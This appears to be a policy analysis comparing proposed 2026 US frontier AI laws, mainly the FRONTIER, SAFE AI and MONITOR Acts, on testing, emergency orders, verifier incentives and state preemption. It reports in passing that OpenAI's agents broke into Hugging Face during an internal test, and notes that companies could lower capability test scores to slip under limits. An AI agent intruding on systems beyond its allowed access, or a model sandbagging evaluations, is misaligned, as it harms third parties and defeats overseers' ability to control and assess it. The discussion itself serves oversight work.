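On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions separately as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They left out the whistleblower protection and the money for CAISI. The ban on state laws lost its expiry date but became narrower. It covered disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, so A.B. 2013 would probably have survived. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the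 three states' frontier laws as targets. The ban also didn't depend on the federal duties surviving in court, so if judges had struck down the federal disclosure rules, states might have been unable to replace them.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan in early December but hadn't formally joined the revised version.

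Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organisations |
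| Approval before release | No | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Yes |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, for a serious and immediate danger | Government can block dangerous models |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | CAISI can set them | None |
| Effect on state laws | July version displaces them on three subjects, November version keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

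Several other proposals overlap with these. The AI Kill Switch Act, the July bill from Lieu and Moran, would let the government order shutdowns. It would also require the largest developers to be able to shut down their own systems and to keep forensic records of failures, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A September Senate draft would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and preempt state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

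Companies have made their own proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a frontier developer's plan to write state laws on frontier AI into federal law and then preempt the states. In October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill from Anthropic.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Even a ban needs evaluators to decide whether a model has one of the forbidden traits.

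### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The July text covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and larger developers have more duties.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report on each model at release, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
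| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

This would close two gaps in the state laws. Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt, so once OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, it would probably have had to report it. The government could also fine developers of any size for failing to report, by up to $1 million per violation per day.

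But a company that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still not need a safety framework or audit, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, though they would need to lower it if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation.

### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose each bill is fully in force. On Monday, an evaluator finds that a very large developer's new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer plans to release the model on Friday.

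| | Who in government learns of it | Who can stop the release | If no official acts by Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by Thursday | The Secretary, with an emergency order | The developer can release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, on Monday | The Secretary | The model still has to meet federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, at the latest when it considers approval | The regulator, by refusing approval | The developer can't release the model |

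Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent to wait.

The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then justify the order and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. A final order needs written reasons and lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation can bring up to ten years in prison. Congressional committees get a copy of each order within three days, but the public might not hear about an order for weeks, because the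 Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The trigger for these orders is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths in one incident. A risk that exists now can therefore qualify even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary who wanted to stop this model could probably do so, but a reluctant one could argue that no attack was about to happen.

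The bill is much weaker if the verifier finds poor safeguards but no imminent risk. The verifier recommends fixes, and the developer has to describe its response. The bill doesn't require the developer to adopt the fixes or delay the release, though later regulations might. Under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

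Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would know on Monday because the evaluator works for it. Evaluators would also test models before internal deployment, so the company couldn't use this model for its own research while it argued about the release.

Under the MONITOR Act, a model can't be released until the regulator approves it, so an overworked or undecided regulator would hold back harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Approval before release also wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test.

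The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, if the Commerce Department had acted on that ground in June 2026, it would have had to give Anthropic written reasons and a hearing. Officials could try to avoid these requirements by citing another security concern, so the clause may protect developers less than it seems to.

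### Who pays the evaluator

The Foundation for American Innovation prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards fixed in law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. But under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard for verifiers to judge.

A model that would bring $2 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so one honest verifier might estimate 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100. The developer has a reason to hire the first, whose estimate would let the model pass.

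The bill lets each very large developer choose its verifier, and no provision suggests that anyone else would pay the verifier. It bars developers from tying a yearly auditor's pay to the audit's result, but leaves the equivalent rules for verifiers to regulations. Few companies would need a verifier, and a verifier with five clients paying equal amounts would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Theory predicts that this dependence will make verifiers lenient.

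The sponsors did include some protections. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it changed before the government sees it. Officials can order a further assessment to check the findings. They must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and recommended adequate fixes. GAO would report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

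However, victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may attract firms that would otherwise fear bankruptcy, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work. The Commerce Department could instead assign verifiers to developers and pay them from an industry fee, which would keep the private expertise while preventing developers from choosing their own verifiers.

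The main advantage of the SAFE AI Act is that government evaluators don't depend on developers for their fees. They may still hope for a job at a company they inspect, so the government should rotate evaluators and limit their moves to those companies.

### Staff, money and an 18-month wait

Government testing needs more public money than private verification does. Five evaluators at each of six companies would take 30 people. CAISI's entire 2026 budget could pay for about that many testers, with no money left for staff to write the safety standards.

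The FRONTIER Act needs fewer government testers but still creates a lot of work. A new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and changes to models, and to set up channels for incident reports. Federal agencies have often missed easier AI deadlines. The July text authorises no money for this work, apart from a registration fee that covers only the cost of registration.

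Delay would be especially damaging here because very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one able to do the work. If the department used all 180 days to write its rules, verification would start no sooner than about 18 months after the bill passed. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an administration that disliked verification could prevent it by licensing no one. Lawmakers could fix this by setting a date after which CAISI must do the assessments if no verifier is available.

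Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Eighteen months before the Hugging Face intrusion, California's S.B. 53 didn't yet contain rules on safety frameworks or incident reports. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, just as a new president took office.

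Some delay is defensible, since the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. But incident reporting, evaluator access and whistleblower protections don't need finished safety standards and could start within weeks.

The emergency powers in both bills would take effect immediately or almost immediately, but for the first year or more the Secretary would have few independent testers to advise on which models to stop. An early order might rest on evidence as weak as critics found it to be for the June controls on Anthropic, although the developer would at least have a way to challenge the order.

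### If the executive won't enforce the law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so a verifier's warning doesn't oblige anyone to act. Congress would hear about every order but not about warnings that the Secretary ignored. If the Secretary had to send committees each warning, with reasons for any decision not to act, the committees could question the Secretary while there was still time to act.

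State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could enforce parts of the bill. They could sue over missing incident reports or audits, but not to enforce an emergency order. A state's lawsuit would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, and might never resume if the federal case ended in a binding settlement. A US attorney general friendly to the company could therefore end a state's case by suing and agreeing to a lenient settlement.

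The MONITOR Act protects the public better if the regulator does nothing, but not if it approves everything. The SAFE AI Act relies less on officials because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might have been able to sue OpenAI under such a rule without waiting for California to do so. But liability can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

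These weaknesses are a good reason to preserve stronger state laws. If federal officials stopped enforcing minimum national standards, a state could still enforce its own law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have removed much of that backup.

### Limiting the pace of development

Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials slow AI development. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause under which CAISI could make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

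Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. If a company were allowed to increase its computing by no more than 50% a year, an auditor could check its records for compliance. A limit on capabilities would depend on test scores, which a company can lower by making less effort to get high ones. But more efficient training methods would weaken an input limit over time, so CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

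Two milder bills would prepare for a slowdown without requiring one. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much of the research and development of later models AI systems do, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A July bill from Schiff, Republican Senator Jim Banks and others would let developers agree with each other to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they give written notice first, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Such agreements could work quickly, but any company that expected to gain from a rival's delay could refuse to join.

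### What critics want changed

Technology companies mostly want one national rule. Their trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and it is of little use for judging frontier bills. State laws on how employers and other businesses use AI are more likely to slow adoption than state frontier laws are, and even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left most of those business-use laws in force.

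Obernolte and the Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin presented that version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By contrast, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A federal minimum could still reduce duplication if it let companies send the same report to federal and state officials.

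Defenders of state laws object to any federal ceiling on them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's office replied that the federal government could implement these standards better and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. But enforcing a federal rule doesn't let a state respond to a danger Congress overlooked, and Trahan largely conceded the point in the November revision.

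Others find the bills too weak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups demanded, at a minimum, binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act gives states that freedom and requires independent evaluation of the very largest developers. Obernolte defended the July version by saying that rules must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". That is a reason to choose standards carefully, but not to leave a developer free to ignore its verifier's advice. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three demands, although most of it would take effect late.

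Developers that publish their models' weights have a different reason to object. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold, so a small firm that adapts a large open model might itself become a frontier developer. Franklin says the bill targets a "handful of companies", not start-ups. The sponsors could make that clear by exempting firms that add only a little compute to someone else's model.

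An emergency order would also have limited effect on an open model. It would cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using them. For open models, testing before release therefore matters far more than the power to stop them afterwards.
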